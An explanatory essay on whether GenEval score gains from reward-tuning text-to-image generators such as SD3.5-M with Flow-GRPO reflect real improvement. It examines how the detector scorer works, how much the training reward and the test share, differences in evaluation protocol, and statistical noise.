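# Whether compositional benchmark gains after reward tuning reflect real improvement in image generators

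## Compositional prompts, reward tuning and the meanings of improvement

A text-to-image generator is a machine-learning model that produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. A compositional prompt combines several requirements, such as the number, colours and positions of objects. A generator that can draw a convincing dog and a convincing cup may still fail when the prompt specifies how to arrange them. Developers often try to correct this with reward tuning, in which they use an automatic scorer to rate the generator's images and then train the generator further to raise its scores.

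*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to raise the score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), an openly available image generator, from 0.63 to 0.95 on GenEval, a benchmark of 553 short compositional prompts. The reward came from the same scorer that grades the benchmark. Such a gain may mean that people now get the picture they asked for, or something narrower. To tell which, we need to know how the generator, the tuning and the scorer work, and to decide what "better" should mean.

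### From noise to an image

Most current image generators are diffusion models or flow-matching models. Both start from a grid of random numbers, called noise, and turn it into a picture over a series of steps. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) explains that a diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually corrupts images with noise, while a flow-matching model learns a velocity, which is the direction and speed at which each number in the grid should change at each moment. SD3.5-M is a flow-matching model.

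Training such a model is simple to describe. Take a real image $x_0$ and some noise $x_1$, and mix them in a proportion $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

The straight line from image to noise has the velocity $x_1 - x_0$, and the network learns to predict it from the mixture. Generation starts from pure noise at $t = 1$ and follows the predicted velocity back to $t = 0$, by default in 40 steps for SD3.5-M. A text encoder, itself a neural network, turns the prompt into vectors, which the generator's network receives at every step along with the half-finished image.

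The usual sampler adds no randomness after the starting noise. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes the image as a function of the prompt and the seed, the number that determines that noise. Whether the image is correct can depend on the seed, so a generator has a success rate on each prompt. Much of the argument about reward tuning concerns what happens to that rate.

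### Why three red cups left of a dog are harder than a dog

Compositional prompts are harder to satisfy than simple ones because every condition has to hold in the same image. Almost any picture with a dog in it satisfies "a dog", but "three red cups left of a dog" also requires the right number of cups, in the right color and position. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2025), a survey of compositional failures, gives an example with three requirements that are each met 70% of the time. If they were independent, all three would be met in $0.7^3$, or 34%, of images. The survey puts the likely figure nearer 20% because the requirements interfere with each other, as when enforcing a layout makes the count wrong.

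The individual requirements also differ in difficulty. Zhang and Liu drew 32 images from SD3.5-M for every GenEval prompt and found 84% correct where the prompt named a single object, 37% where it named two objects with a colour each, and 16% where it named two objects and their relative position. (They used a rule that also rejects surplus objects, so these figures run below the published ones.)

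Explanations for these failures do not fully agree. For counting errors, Vatsa and colleagues point to the attention layers, which process the whole image in parallel and have no step for counting objects one by one. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GENEVAL*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, illustrate two typical colour errors, in which the two objects swap colours or a colour leaks into the background. They also found that one generator, IF-XL, tended to put the first-named object on the left whatever position the prompt specified. Larger versions of the same generator did better at counting and colour binding but no better at position, which led the researchers to suspect the training data or the text encoder. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that common text encoders do not preserve enough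 information about spatial relations. *ORCA* (2026) argues instead that the encoder keeps the structure of the sentence, but in a form shaped by language modelling, and that the training objective does not directly reward matching that form to the image. The flow-matching objective above fits this description at least in that it has no term for the number of cups.

Vatsa and colleagues conclude that current methods and simple scaling cannot close the gap, which is too strong a claim for short prompts. In *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), people who judged GenEval images accepted 96.7% of those that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a Google model, generated from expanded versions of the prompts. The claim has more support for longer prompts, since the same study found that accuracy tends to fall as prompts include more parts.

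### Reward tuning and the KL penalty

Reward tuning adds the missing incentive from outside. The generator before tuning is the base model, and the result is the tuned model. Flow-GRPO works on one prompt at a time and draws a group of 24 images for it. A deterministic sampler offers little to explore, so Liu and colleagues add a controlled amount of fresh noise at each step during training, and they use 10 steps instead of 40 to save time. The scorer then gives each image a reward $R_i$, and the method compares that reward with the rest of the group:

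$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The quantity $A_i$ is the advantage. Training makes the sequence of steps that produced an image more probable if the image's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose 6 of the 24 images are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other 18 get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct image has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 24 images get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

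Flow-GRPO gives partial credit. If a prompt asks for four cups and the image shows three, the image receives $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$. For a position prompt, an image receives some credit for the right objects and the rest for the right arrangement, but the arrangement is scored all-or-nothing. Zhang and Liu note that if the base model succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ images contains no success with probability $(1-p)^G$. With $G = 24$, that is under 2% of groups at $p = 0.16$ but 79% at $p = 0.01$. A prompt that the base model almost never solves can therefore contribute little by itself, and any progress on it has to come mostly from successes on other prompts, which update the same network.

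Without a constraint, this procedure pushes the generator towards whatever the scorer rates highly. The usual constraint is a KL penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a flow-matching model, the penalty reduces to the squared difference between the velocities that the tuned and base models predict at the same point. Training subtracts this difference, with a weight of 0.04 in the GenEval runs, from the reward, so a departure from the base model is favoured only if it raises the reward by more than the weighted penalty.

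### How GenEval marks an image

GenEval uses a detector scorer: an object detector finds things in the picture, and fixed rules decide whether they match the prompt. Take "a photo of a red cup left of a dog". (GenEval tests colour and position in separate prompts, but this one exercises every part of the scorer.)

The scorer first runs an object detector, Mask2Former, trained on COCO, a collection of photographs with labels for 80 classes of everyday object. For each object, the detector returns a class name, a confidence, a rectangular box and a mask marking the object's pixels. The scorer keeps detections with a confidence above 0.3, and the image fails if no cup or no dog remains. Counting prompts have a stricter threshold of 0.9, because the detector tends to report surplus boxes when several objects of one class are close together. Ghosh and colleagues found that the stricter threshold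 raised agreement with human counts from 0.37 to 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

The scorer then checks colour. It crops the image to the cup's box and paints everything outside the mask grey. CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a caption, compares the crop with captions such as "a photo of a red cup" for ten colours. The image fails if the best match is any colour other than red.

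Position depends on the boxes alone. Ghosh and colleagues compare the horizontal centres $x$ of the two boxes and demand a margin that grows with their widths $w$:

$$x_{\text{cup}} < x_{\text{dog}} - 0.1\,(w_{\text{cup}} + w_{\text{dog}})$$

If a cup is 100 pixels wide and a dog is 200 pixels wide, the cup's centre must be more than 30 pixels to the left of the dog's. The margin is needed because people do not see two nearly merged objects as side by side.

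GenEval scores each image as correct or incorrect. It averages these scores over four images per prompt, then over the prompts for each skill. The overall score is the unweighted mean of the six skill scores.

| Skill | Prompts | Example | What the scorer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a dog | the object is present |
| Two objects | 99 | a book and a laptop | both are present |
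| Counting | 80 | three cups | the exact number, from two to four |
| Colours | 94 | a red bicycle | object and colour |
| Position | 100 | a cup left of an umbrella | both objects and their arrangement |
| Attribute binding | 100 | a black kite and a green bear | both objects, each in its own colour |

GenEval's official rule sets no upper limit on the number of objects outside the counting skill, so an image of three books and two laptops passes for the prompt "a book and a laptop". Zhang and Liu prefer a strict rule that requires exactly the requested number of each object.

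Ghosh and colleagues checked the scorer against 6,000 human annotations of 1,200 images. It agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. Those figures describe generators from 2023 and earlier, none of which had been tuned against this scorer. They also report that the colour step makes errors on objects with holes, that overlapping objects of one class merge into a single box, and that the detector, which was trained on photographs, is less reliable on clip art. Kamath and colleagues add that a correct picture of a suitcase under a table probably fails, because the two objects' boxes overlap heavily.

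The main alternative is a visual question answering (VQA) judge, such as the one in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026). It splits the prompt into questions like "How many cups are there?", asks a vision-language model those questions about the image, and uses the answers to evaluate the image. It needs no fixed list of object classes or rule about boxes, but it has its own errors, including a tendency to answer "yes".

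### Four things that "real improvement" can mean

Most users care whether more images are correct at the first attempt. The right measure of this is human-judged accuracy, the share of images that people say match the prompt, with one image generated per prompt and no selection. A scorer can only estimate that share, and Zhang and Liu describe a case where the estimate is wrong. For "a purple bear", SD3.5-M draws a purple toy, which the detector labels a teddy bear, so the image fails. A version tuned without the KL penalty draws the kind of bear that passes the detector. The score for that prompt rises, although many people would have accepted the toy.

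Improvement can also mean transfer, where the gain holds for content absent from the tuning, such as other objects, higher counts and new combinations. Flow-GRPO's training set did not include GenEval's test prompts, but its prompts came from the same templates and COCO vocabulary. Bhatnagar's test set includes 140 prompts about everyday objects outside COCO, which the reward's detector has no class for.

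A stronger claim is that the tuned model can draw what the base model could not. "Could not" must be quantified, because sampling can never show that a success rate is exactly zero. If 32 base images for a prompt are all wrong, the success rate is below 9% with 95% confidence; 128 failures lower the bound to 2.3%. Zhang and Liu call it sharpening when tuning makes frequent what the base model already drew sometimes, and unlocking when the tuned model produces what the base model did not produce in the stated number of samples. Sharpening is still useful to anyone who wants a single image per prompt, though it can often be achieved without training by drawing several images and keeping the best.

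Finally, users may not prefer the tuned model's images. A picture can match its prompt and still be ugly, so Kamath and colleagues asked their annotators about match and quality separately. Liu and colleagues tuned a model with and without a KL penalty, and both versions scored 0.95 on GenEval. On DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality, the version with the penalty scored 4.01, close to the base model's 4.07, while the version without it scored 2.77. ImageReward, a model that predicts human preference, gave 1.03 with the penalty, 0.44 without it and 0.87 for the base model. These automatic scores are no substitute for asking people, but they show a difference between the two versions that the GenEval scores do not.

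Tuning can improve a model in one sense but not in others. In an invented example, a base model draws "a red cup left of a dog" correctly in 25 images out of 100. After tuning, it draws the scene correctly in 90, but all 90 show the same cup and the same dog against the same pale wall. Accuracy has improved, but tuning did not unlock the ability to draw this scene, since the base model already managed it one time in four. A user who wants some variety may well prefer the base model's correct images. Finding out whether the gain transfers would require testing other prompts, such as "a violin left of a lighthouse."

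It makes sense to start with the checks that need no new images. These cover what the reward and the test have in common, whether the published scores follow one protocol, and how much of the gain the detector's known errors could produce. Repeated samples from the base model then show whether tuning sharpened abilities the model already had or unlocked new ones, and prompts with held-out objects, counts and combinations test whether the gains transfer. Next, scorers unrelated to the reward rate the same images, and then people judge them. The human judgments settle the accuracy claim and show which automatic scorers are reliable on tuned images. Benchmarks by other groups test transfer more broadly, as do harder ones where GenEval scores are already near the maximum. Prompts from real users and preference arenas, where people choose between two images, address the question of taste. The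 last check is whether human-judged accuracy keeps rising during training for as long as the reward does.

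## Finding what the reward and the test have in common

The first check is to list everything that the training and the test share, because each shared element limits what a higher score can show. This mostly takes reading, since papers on tuned generators usually describe the training prompts and the reward in their experimental set-up. The training and the test can share any of five things: the exact wording of the prompts, the templates that produced them, the objects and colours that fill the templates, the rules for judging an image from its detections, and the weights of the neural networks that make those detections.

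| Layer | Shared in Flow-GRPO? | If training and test share it, a gain can still show that |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt strings | No | the model draws those particular scenes better, from fresh noise |
| Prompt templates | Yes | it handles new combinations within the same sentence forms |
| Objects and colours | Yes | it recombines familiar objects and colours |
| Scoring rules | Yes, though the reward adds partial credit | its images meet the benchmark's definitions of "left of" or "red" |
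| Scorer weights | Yes | its images satisfy these networks, whatever a person or another detector would decide |

These layers vary independently. A developer could keep every test prompt out of training and still train against the detector that scores the test, or could train on the test prompts with a reward from an unrelated judge. The label "held out" therefore means little unless it specifies what was held out. *GuidanceNFT* (2026), a paper on a newer tuning method, describes all its evaluations as held out with respect to prompts, and greys out every score whose evaluator was also the training objective. *DiffusionNFT* (2025) also greys out what it calls in-domain rewards. A grey GenEval score means that the model was trained against the detector that scores it, even if the prompts were new.

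### Flow-GRPO's training prompts

Liu and colleagues generated their training prompts with GenEval's scripts, which fill fixed templates with random combinations. They removed the test prompts from the training set, and any prompts that differ from them only in the order of the objects. If the test includes "a photo of a book and a laptop", the training set cannot include "a photo of a laptop and a book".

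How much this separation achieves depends on the skill, because the templates allow very different numbers of prompts. With 80 object classes and counts from two to four, there are only 240 possible counting prompts. The test uses 80 of them, which leaves at most 160 for training. A model that meets "three cups" in the test may well have practised on "two cups" and "four cups". For position, 80 classes and four relations (left of, right of, above and below) give about 25,000 prompts, of which the test uses 100. Attribute binding allows hundreds of thousands. A high score on attribute binding is therefore decent evidence that the model can put familiar words together in new ways, whereas a high counting score comes from prompts that sit very close to the training set. (The single-object test covers all 80 classes, so removing its prompts leaves nothing to train on.)

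Position prompts also have a gap that a check on word order would miss. "A cup left of a dog" and "a dog right of a cup" describe the same picture, but they differ in the relation as well as the order. The example that Liu and colleagues give is an "and" prompt, and they do not mention mirrored relations. If the training set is large, many test scenes could recur in mirrored form. I would not expect this to change the result much, since

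 the reward never gives the model a finished picture to copy, but anyone who has the prompt files can count the mirrored pairs.

Liu and colleagues also set how often each skill appears in training, based on the base model's initial accuracy on the six tasks. Prompts for position, counting, attribute binding, colours, two objects and single objects appear in the ratio 7:5:3:1:1:0, so position prompts make up 41% of the total. This is a sensible use of training time, and it also means that training follows the benchmark's own list of skills and concentrates on those where the base model lost the most points.

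### The reward and the marker

For a counting prompt, the reward compares the number of objects the detector finds, $N_{\text{gen}}$, with the number requested, $N_{\text{ref}}$:

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}}$$

If the prompt specifies three cups and the detector finds five, the reward is $1 - 2/3$, or about 0.33. If the prompt specifies two and the detector finds five, the formula gives −0.5. The benchmark would mark both images wrong. The reward gives the same kind of partial credit for colour prompts as for position prompts.

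Partial credit lets the model learn even from a group with no complete success. It also makes the average training reward different from a GenEval score. *GuidanceNFT* separately reports the training reward, which includes partial credit and negative values, and the share of images that pass.

The reward and the test add up points differently, but both start from the same detections. Liu and colleagues state that they use GenEval's official evaluation pipeline, and they describe the reward rules in the same passage without mentioning another detector. They are more explicit about their second task, in which the model has to write given words on a sign. The reward for that task measures how many characters are wrong, and they note that it also serves as their measure of text accuracy.

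### What the scores rose by

| Skill | Share of training prompts | SD3.5-M | After Flow-GRPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 41% | 0.24 | 0.99 | +0.75 |
| Counting | 29% | 0.50 | 0.95 | +0.45 |
| Attribute binding | 18% | 0.52 | 0.86 | +0.34 |
| Two objects | 6% | 0.78 | 0.99 | +0.21 |
| Colours | 6% | 0.81 | 0.92 | +0.11 |
| Single object | 0% | 0.98 | 1.00 | +0.02 |
| Overall | | 0.63 | 0.95 | +0.32 |

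Position accounts for about 40% of the overall gain, close to its share of the training prompts. The table cannot show whether skills improved more because they received more practice or because they had more room to improve, since the weakest skills also received the most practice. The two-object score rose by 0.21 with only 6% of the prompts, probably because position and attribute-binding prompts also require two objects.

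There is better evidence that the gain depends on this particular reward. *DiffusionNFT* evaluated three official Flow-GRPO checkpoints, each tuned from SD3.5-M on a different reward. On GenEval, the checkpoint tuned on GenEval scored 0.95, the one tuned on text rendering scored 0.66, and the one tuned on PickScore, a model that predicts which image people prefer, scored 0.54, below the base model's 0.63. On text accuracy, the text-tuned checkpoint scored 0.92 and the other two scored 0.66 and 0.68, against 0.59 for the base model. Of the three rewards, only GenEval's own criteria raised the GenEval score by about 30 points, and that would be true whether the model had learned to compose scenes or just to produce images that the detector scores highly.

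The overlap also affects comparisons between models. Liu and colleagues report that their tuned model outperforms OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.84 overall in their table, with 0.75 on position and 0.61 on attribute binding. Their model had received feedback from the marker on thousands of images before the test. The comparison shows that a small open model can reach a very high score on this benchmark with such feedback, but it is weak evidence that the model follows prompts better than GPT-4o in general.

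### Later models tuned on GenEval

Several later methods keep Flow-GRPO's arrangement but change the learning algorithm. *TempFlow-GRPO* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2025) assigns credit to the individual generation steps differently. It keeps the rest of the set-up consistent with Flow-GRPO's, including 24 images per group, and reports a higher GenEval score than Flow-GRPO. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (Wang and Yu, 2025) changes how noise enters the sampling during training and otherwise follows Flow-GRPO's settings. Both methods therefore share four of the five layers with the test, all except the prompt strings.

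Wang and Yu reached 0.97 and describe performance on the benchmark as "nearing saturation". They also got 0.97 when they reran Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty, two points above its original result. A two-point difference between methods is thus no larger than the difference between two runs of one method, so it is weak evidence that one method is better.

The other results fall in the same range. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports 0.96. *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching* (2026) reports 0.94 for a version of SD3.5-M that needs only four generation steps, and *DualHeads* (2026) reports 0.90 for another fast version. The skill profiles differ more than the totals, so training with the same marker can evidently produce models with different weaknesses. *DualHeads* reports 0.90 on position but only 0.76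 on attribute binding, while *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching* reports 0.87 on position and 0.94 on attribute binding.

Most of these papers study optimisation, so it makes sense for them to use the same reward and test. *DiffusionRVGE* (2026) adopts *DiffusionNFT*'s evaluation protocol and datasets so that readers can compare the two methods directly. If two methods pursue the same reward from the same base model, the score shows which one optimises it better, and the training curves show how quickly. The problem comes when someone treats the same score as a measure of how well the generator follows prompts.

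### Looser kinds of overlap

Some developers avoid the benchmark's detector in training but stay close to the benchmark in other ways. In *Dense Latent Reward Alignment for Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models*, Khan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a critic, a neural network that scores half-finished images, and used it as the reward. They wrote prompts from templates for counting, colour, position and attribute binding, following GenEval's structure, and had OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 draw a picture for each. They removed the 25–30% of images with errors or unwanted styles, which left about 5,000. Then they corrupted the prompts in controlled ways. For a picture of a pink cat and yellow scissors, the correct prompt scores 1, a prompt with one wrong colour 0.75, one with both colours wrong 0.5, and one with both objects replaced 0.

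The critic does not use GenEval's detector, but the model tuned on this critic scored 90.65% on GenEval, up from 55.34% for the base model. Models tuned on two other critics, both trained on general human preferences, reached about 69%. A model can hardly learn the quirks of a detector that had no part in its reward, so these results suggest that much of a gain this large is possible even when the reward does not share the scorer's weights.

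It does not settle the matter, because the critic evidently gives higher scores for a clean, well-lit style as well as for correctness. Khan and colleagues collected images that a vision-language model had rated fully correct, and the critic gave those from GPT-Image-1.5 an average of 0.97 and those from SD3.5-M an average of 0.82. Objects in clean pictures may also be easier for GenEval's detector to find. Khan and colleagues call GenEval in-domain for their model, which was trained on GenEval prompts, and they base their main claims on other benchmarks.

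*Know Your Step* (Yue, Ye and colleagues, 2026) has a different problem, which is that its main results table does not separate the rewards used in training from the other measures. For the compositional task, the researchers trained on the sum of four rewards: GenEval, PickScore, CLIP score and HPS-v2.1, another preference model. The table reports all four alongside two measures outside the training objective, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. The appendix explains the difference, and the paper's table for its other task does separate the two groups. With eight generation steps, the tuned SD3.5-M rose from 68% to 82% on GenEval and from 0.947 to 1.170 on ImageReward. The ImageReward gain is better evidence of a general improvement because the model was not trained on that measure.

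Yue and colleagues say they used "the prompt dataset provided by GenEval", following Flow-GRPO. That could mean the 553 test prompts or the separate training prompts that Liu and colleagues generated for Flow-GRPO. The reference to Flow-GRPO makes the second reading more likely, but the first layer of the table can't be settled without checking the prompt file.

Scorers with different names may still not be independent of each other. PickScore and the aesthetic score in Flow-GRPO's evaluation both build on CLIP, and GenEval uses CLIP in its colour step. When Liu and colleagues tuned on PickScore without a KL penalty, the images for a given prompt became nearly identical, but measured image quality held up, which they attribute to overlap between PickScore and the quality measures.

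| Source | SD3.5-M before | After tuning | Layers shared with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.95 | all but prompt strings |
| Wang and Yu | 0.63 | 0.97 | all but prompt strings |
| *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* | 0.63 | 0.96 | rules and weights at least |
| *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching* | 0.63 | 0.94 | rules and weights at least |
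| *DualHeads* | 0.63 | 0.90 | rules and weights at least |
| Yue and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.82 | rules and weights at least, among four rewards |
| Khan and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.91 | templates, but not the detector |

The "before" scores should all be the same, since they describe the same untuned model. They range from 0.55 to 0.68, so differences between rows partly reflect how each group ran the test.

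### When training on the test's rule is just practice

There is a good defence of training on the same rule that the test uses. Someone who asks for three cups wants three cups, and the counting reward gives full marks for exactly three, so a model that trains on it is practising the skill, much as a pupil practises addition on exercises from the textbook that supplied the exam. The test prompts are new, and the model never sees a correct picture that it could memorise. Liu and colleagues call GenEval a "verifiable" reward, a term from language-model training, where a program can check a mathematical answer and people don't generally think less of a model's arithmetic because it was rewarded for correct sums. They also found gains on objects and counts that they had left out of training, which is what practice should produce.

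I find this persuasive for the rule

 itself, but a program that checks a sum reads the answer directly, whereas GenEval's rule sees only what a neural network reports about the picture. The defence assumes that those reports are accurate, and that they stay accurate on the images that tuning produces.

Suppose the prompt is "three cups" and, for simplicity, the reward is all-or-nothing. Of 24 images, 6 show three cups and pass. Another 2 show four cups but also pass, because two of the cups overlap and the detector merges them into one box. With 8 passes, each passing image has an advantage of about 1.4 and every other image about −0.7. Training therefore makes the two wrong images more likely by the same rule as the six right ones. An image of three overlapping cups that the detector counts as two gets a negative advantage, although it is correct. The model may learn to space its cups apart,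 which doesn't harm accuracy, or to overlap the surplus ones, which does. Before tuning, such detector errors only add noise to the measurement, but tuning trains the model on them.

The defence also assumes that the rule matches what people mean, which is truer for some skills than others. There is little to dispute about counting. "Left of" is less clear, because GenEval judges it by the distance between the centres of two boxes, and a model can satisfy that by pasting two objects side by side in a scene that makes no sense. Colour is judged by which caption CLIP scores as closest. Position has the largest gain in Flow-GRPO's table, and its rule is a rougher stand-in for the request than the counting rule is.

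## Putting the scores under one protocol

The published GenEval scores for untuned SD3.5-M differ by up to 13 points, mostly because groups generated and scored their images differently. A gain is evidence about tuning only if the scores before and after tuning come from the same procedure.

### Rewritten prompts

The text given to the generator has the largest measured effect on scores of any protocol choice. Many developers first have a language model expand the benchmark's short prompt into a detailed description, partly because generators often learn from long captions. *i1* (2026), which describes an openly released generator, rewrites every test prompt to match the length of the prompts used in training.

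Kamath and colleagues ran six generators on GenEval with both the original prompts and expanded versions from the code repository of Bagel, an open image model.

| Generator | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 79.6 | +16.7 |
| SD3.5-large | 69.6 | 82.5 | +12.9 |
| SD3-medium | 69.8 | 79.2 | +9.4 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 86.1 | +7.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 82.1 | +6.7 |
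| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 87.2 | +5.8 |

The three generators that gained most did so despite losing the ends of many rewritten prompts. They process prompts partly through CLIP, which cuts text off after 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). Kamath and colleagues found that the lost text was mostly about style.

Rewriting the prompts for only one model can also reverse a ranking. Gemini leads Flux by 12.5 points on the original prompts and by 2.5 on the rewritten ones, but a table that compared Flux's score on the rewritten prompts with Gemini's score on the originals would put Flux 4 points ahead.

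Rewriting prompts is still a legitimate way to improve results, since people also accepted more of the images from rewritten prompts, and users benefit when their application expands prompts. But that improvement comes from the language model, so a study of reward tuning has to give the base and tuned models identical text. Testing the base model with rewritten prompts would also show how much of the gain was available without any training. *i1* adds that earlier developers rewrote prompts only for particular benchmarks, whereas its own tests use one rewriting instruction throughout.

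### Two rules and two averages

GenEval's official rule accepts extra objects on prompts that don't test counting, while the strict rule rejects them. Zhang and Liu applied both rules to the same images, 32 for each of the 553 prompts.

| Skill | SD3.5-M, official | SD3.5-M, strict | Flow-GRPO, official | Flow-GRPO, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
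| Counting | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Colours | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Position | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Attribute binding | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Mean over prompts | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Mean over skills | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The strict rule lowers the base model's score by 13 points and the tuned model's by 3. The base model often draws an extra book or a second laptop, while the Flow-GRPO reward subtracts credit for surplus objects, so the tuned model has mostly stopped drawing them. The gain is therefore 30 points under the official rule and about 41 under the strict one. Either figure is legitimate if the paper names the rule, but both models need to be scored under the same one. Comparing a strict score for the base model with an official score for the tuned one would give a gain of 43 points, and the reverse would give 27.

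Averaging over skills instead of prompts changes the score by at most one point here, because each skill has 80 to 100 prompts. The choice could matter more on a subset with an uneven mix of skills. A subset can also change which setting scores best. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses 102 of the prompts to choose settings and reports its main results on all 553. The setting that did best on the subset came slightly behind on the full benchmark, at 0.84 against 0.85.

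### Steps, resolution, guidance and scoring code

When Zhang and Liu tested 200 of the prompts under the strict rule, the number of denoising steps and the image size had little effect on the overall score. Going from 25 to 40 steps raised the base model, SD3.5-M, from 0.50 to 0.52 and left the tuned model at 0.91. Generating at 1024 × 1024 pixels instead of 512 × 512 raised the base model's score by 1.5 points. Scores for some skills varied more. Counting scored 0.54, 0.49 and 0.61 in the three base-model runs, but the subset contains only 14 counting prompts. These checks cover ordinary settings, so they don't justify comparing a model that uses 40 steps with one that uses four.

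Guidance controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. At each step the network predicts one velocity with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler amplifies the difference by a chosen factor. Zhang and Liu kept this factor at 4.5 in every run, so their checks don't show its effect. Other groups use different values, and some change the value between benchmarks. *ToPO* (2026), a study of two older Stable Diffusion models, uses a factor of 9.0 and 50 steps for GenEval but 7.5 and 30 steps for T2I-CompBench, another compositional benchmark. This is fine as long as both models in a comparison use the same settings.

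Even the scoring program can affect the result. Bhatnagar scored images with GenEval's released code and with the version used in reinforcement learning, which apparently pass an image's colour channels to the detector in different orders. The scores differed by 3 points for the base model but by at most 0.2 for the two tuned models, so changing the program can raise or lower the measured gain. Scores from the two programs should therefore not be compared with each other.

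### How much of a score is chance

If a generator draws one image for each of $n$ prompts and a share $p$ of them pass, the standard error of the score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 553 prompts and a score of 0.95, the standard error is 0.9 points, so the 95% interval extends about 1.8 points either way. For a skill with 100 prompts and a score of 0.94, the standard error is 2.4 points and the interval extends 4.7 points either way.

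GenEval's standard of four images per prompt reduces this error, but by less than the fourfold increase in images suggests. Each prompt $i$ has its own success rate $p_i$. With $N$ prompts and $m$ images for each, the variance of the score has two parts:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\text{variance of } p_i \text{ between prompts}}{N} + \frac{\text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i)}{N\,m}$$

Generating more images reduces only the second part. The first part depends on which prompts are in the benchmark, so only adding more prompts can reduce it.

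Attribute binding shows how large that first part can be. Zhang and Liu generated 3,200 images with the tuned model, 32 for each of 100 prompts. If those were 3,200 independent tests, the 95% interval around 0.79 would extend 1.4 points on either side. Zhang and Liu used a bootstrap over prompts, which repeatedly draws 100 prompts at random from the list, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score. Their interval extends 5 points because success rates vary widely between prompts. For example, the tuned model failed on all 32 images of "a black kite and a green bear", and running more seeds per prompt would not show how common such prompts are.

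Whether this variation counts as error depends on the claim. For a claim about these 553 prompts alone, only the noise from seeds matters. Most readers want to know about prompts of this kind in general, so for them the choice of prompts matters too.

Testing two models on the same prompts and analysing the difference on each prompt can remove some of the variation from the comparison. Suppose each model generates one image per prompt and their verdicts differ on 40 of the 553 prompts. Model A alone passes 25 of these, and model B alone passes 15. A leads by 10 prompts, or 1.8 percentage points, with a standard error of $\sqrt{40 - 10^2/553}\,/\,553$, or 1.1 points. The 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 4.0 points, which includes zero, so the test has not shown that A is better.

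Many groups still generate a single image per prompt, as *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) notes. *Training-Free Hidden-State Refinement for Flow-Matching Image Generators* (2026) does this with seed 42 for every model, which removes differences in the starting noise. It gives no confidence intervals because, as it acknowledges, one seed cannot show how much results vary between seeds.

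Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated seed noise in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* by scoring each saved model twice with the same seed. Differences in numerical rounding and batching still changed the images slightly. Across 82 evaluations of SD3.5-M models, the difference between the two scores had a standard deviation of 1.81 points. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$, because both scores are noisy, gives 1.3 points for one image per prompt, and using four images per prompt halves that to 0.6. For FLUX.2-klein, a small open generator, the figures are 2.4 and 1.2.

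These estimates are for 400 prompts from GenEval 2, a harder successor to GenEval, and for a score that takes the geometric mean of a VQA judge's marks for the parts of a prompt, so they do not apply directly to GenEval accuracy. They may also be too low, because the calculation treats the two evaluations as independent, while images that start from the same noise probably tend to succeed or fail together. For GenEval itself, the formula above gives a seed noise of at most about 0.5 points at a score of 0.95 and about 1 point at 0.64, with four images per prompt.

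### Which checkpoint, and which training run

Training produces a series of saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, and whether there is a gain can depend on which one is tested. Li and colleagues tuned FLUX.2-klein, which scored 76.4 on GenEval before tuning, with several methods. One method learns by contrasting a critic's revised prompt with a description of the failed image. With that method, the model scored 79.6 after six rounds of training and 72.6 after twelve, which is a gain of 3.2 points or a loss of 3.8 depending on when training stopped.

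Some groups report scores from the final weights, while others use a running average of recent weights, which smooths out the last updates. With SD3.5-M, the method that Li and colleagues propose scored 30.7 on the GenEval 2 measure using the averaged weights and 27.5 using the final weights.

Choosing the checkpoint with the best test score biases the reported score upward. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has a random error of 0.6 points, the highest score will be about 0.9 points too high on average. Developers can avoid this by using separate prompts to choose the checkpoint or by fixing the length of training in advance.

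Scores also vary between training runs. Li and colleagues repeated their own method with several training seeds, and the GenEval scores had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.7 points, depending on the generator. Intervals computed by resampling prompts do not include this variation.

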